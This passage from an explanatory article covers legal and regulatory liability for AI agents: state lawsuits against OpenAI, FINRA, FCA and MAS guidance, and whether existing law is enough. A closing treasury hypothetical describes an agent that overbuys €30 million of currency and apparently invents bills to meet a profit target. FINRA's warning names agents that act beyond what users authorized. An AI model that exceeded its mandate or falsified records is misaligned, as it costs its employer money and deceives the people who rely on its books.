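The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants a court to order changes and to make OpenAI return money and give up profits from the alleged practices. It also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe only $400,000 together. The total could be far larger if the judge counted each misled customer as a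 violation, but the court-ordered changes may well matter more than the penalties.

In a complaint filed in June, the Florida Attorney General's Office also asks a court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm it attributes to his reckless and willful conduct. The allegations concern ChatGPT rather than agents that act inside a company. But if the claim succeeded, other executives would find it harder to leave responsibility for an AI system to the firm.

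### What financial regulators expect

Financial regulators have so far mostly applied existing duties to agents. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that an agent may act without human approval or go beyond what its user intended and authorized, and that its steps may be hard to trace. FINRA suggested that firms track what agents do, restrict their access and decide where a human must be involved. It offered these as points to consider under existing rules and did not create new rules for agents.

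The FCA likewise said in 2025 that it planned no extra regulations for AI and would rely on its existing framework, including the senior managers regime. The Monetary Authority of Singapore went further in November 2025, proposing guidelines on AI risk that cover agents. The guidelines would make boards and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk, and would have firms keep an inventory of where they use AI. American banking regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI.

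An American bank has to supervise its staff and keep accurate books whether or not the guidance covers its agents. But it has less detailed advice on doing that with an agent than with an ordinary statistical model.

### Is existing law enough?

The case for leaving the law alone is that the excuse that an AI agent acted on its own hasn't worked. When California's legislature considered AB 316, its analysts found no example of a defendant who had used it successfully. Air Canada lost a case in which it made a similar argument. Courts can already treat an agent as a tool, hold a company to its duty of care and punish an employee who gives a criminal order. New rules that mention AI could also create loopholes, since lawyers would argue about whether a program counts as AI.

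Supporters of new legislation answer that the absence of successful defenses proves little when the technology is so new. The Organization for Social Media Safety, which sponsored the bill, didn't want to wait decades while companies tried out new theories in court. Lawsuits also require an identifiable defendant, so an anonymous operator running an agent on a private computer may never be sued, whatever defenses the law allows.

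I find the case for relying on existing law convincing when injured outsiders can identify the company responsible. It is weaker for individuals who give vague orders, because fraud law depends on a state of mind that is easier to deny when an agent acted. Legislators could make it a crime to carelessly let an agent falsify records, but that would also punish honest people who trusted bad software. A milder option is for employers to make each employee responsible for checking the records her agent creates, so that failing to check is misconduct even if nobody can prove she wanted the false entries. This wouldn't send a fraudster to prison, but it would remove most of the benefit of not checking.

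In the treasury example, the euro falls five cents after the agent has bought €40 million, and the company loses $1.5 million on the €30 million it didn't need. The bank that sold the euros can hold the company to the purchase, because the company gave the agent the account. The analyst's manager, who is the agent's named owner, has to explain why he approved access to both the trading platform and the ledger. If the analyst wrote the instruction to invent the bills, a prosecutor has strong evidence of fraud. If she only asked for results to be $1 million better, she may escape conviction. The company can still dismiss her, because its policy required her to check the bills every month and she never opened the ledger.
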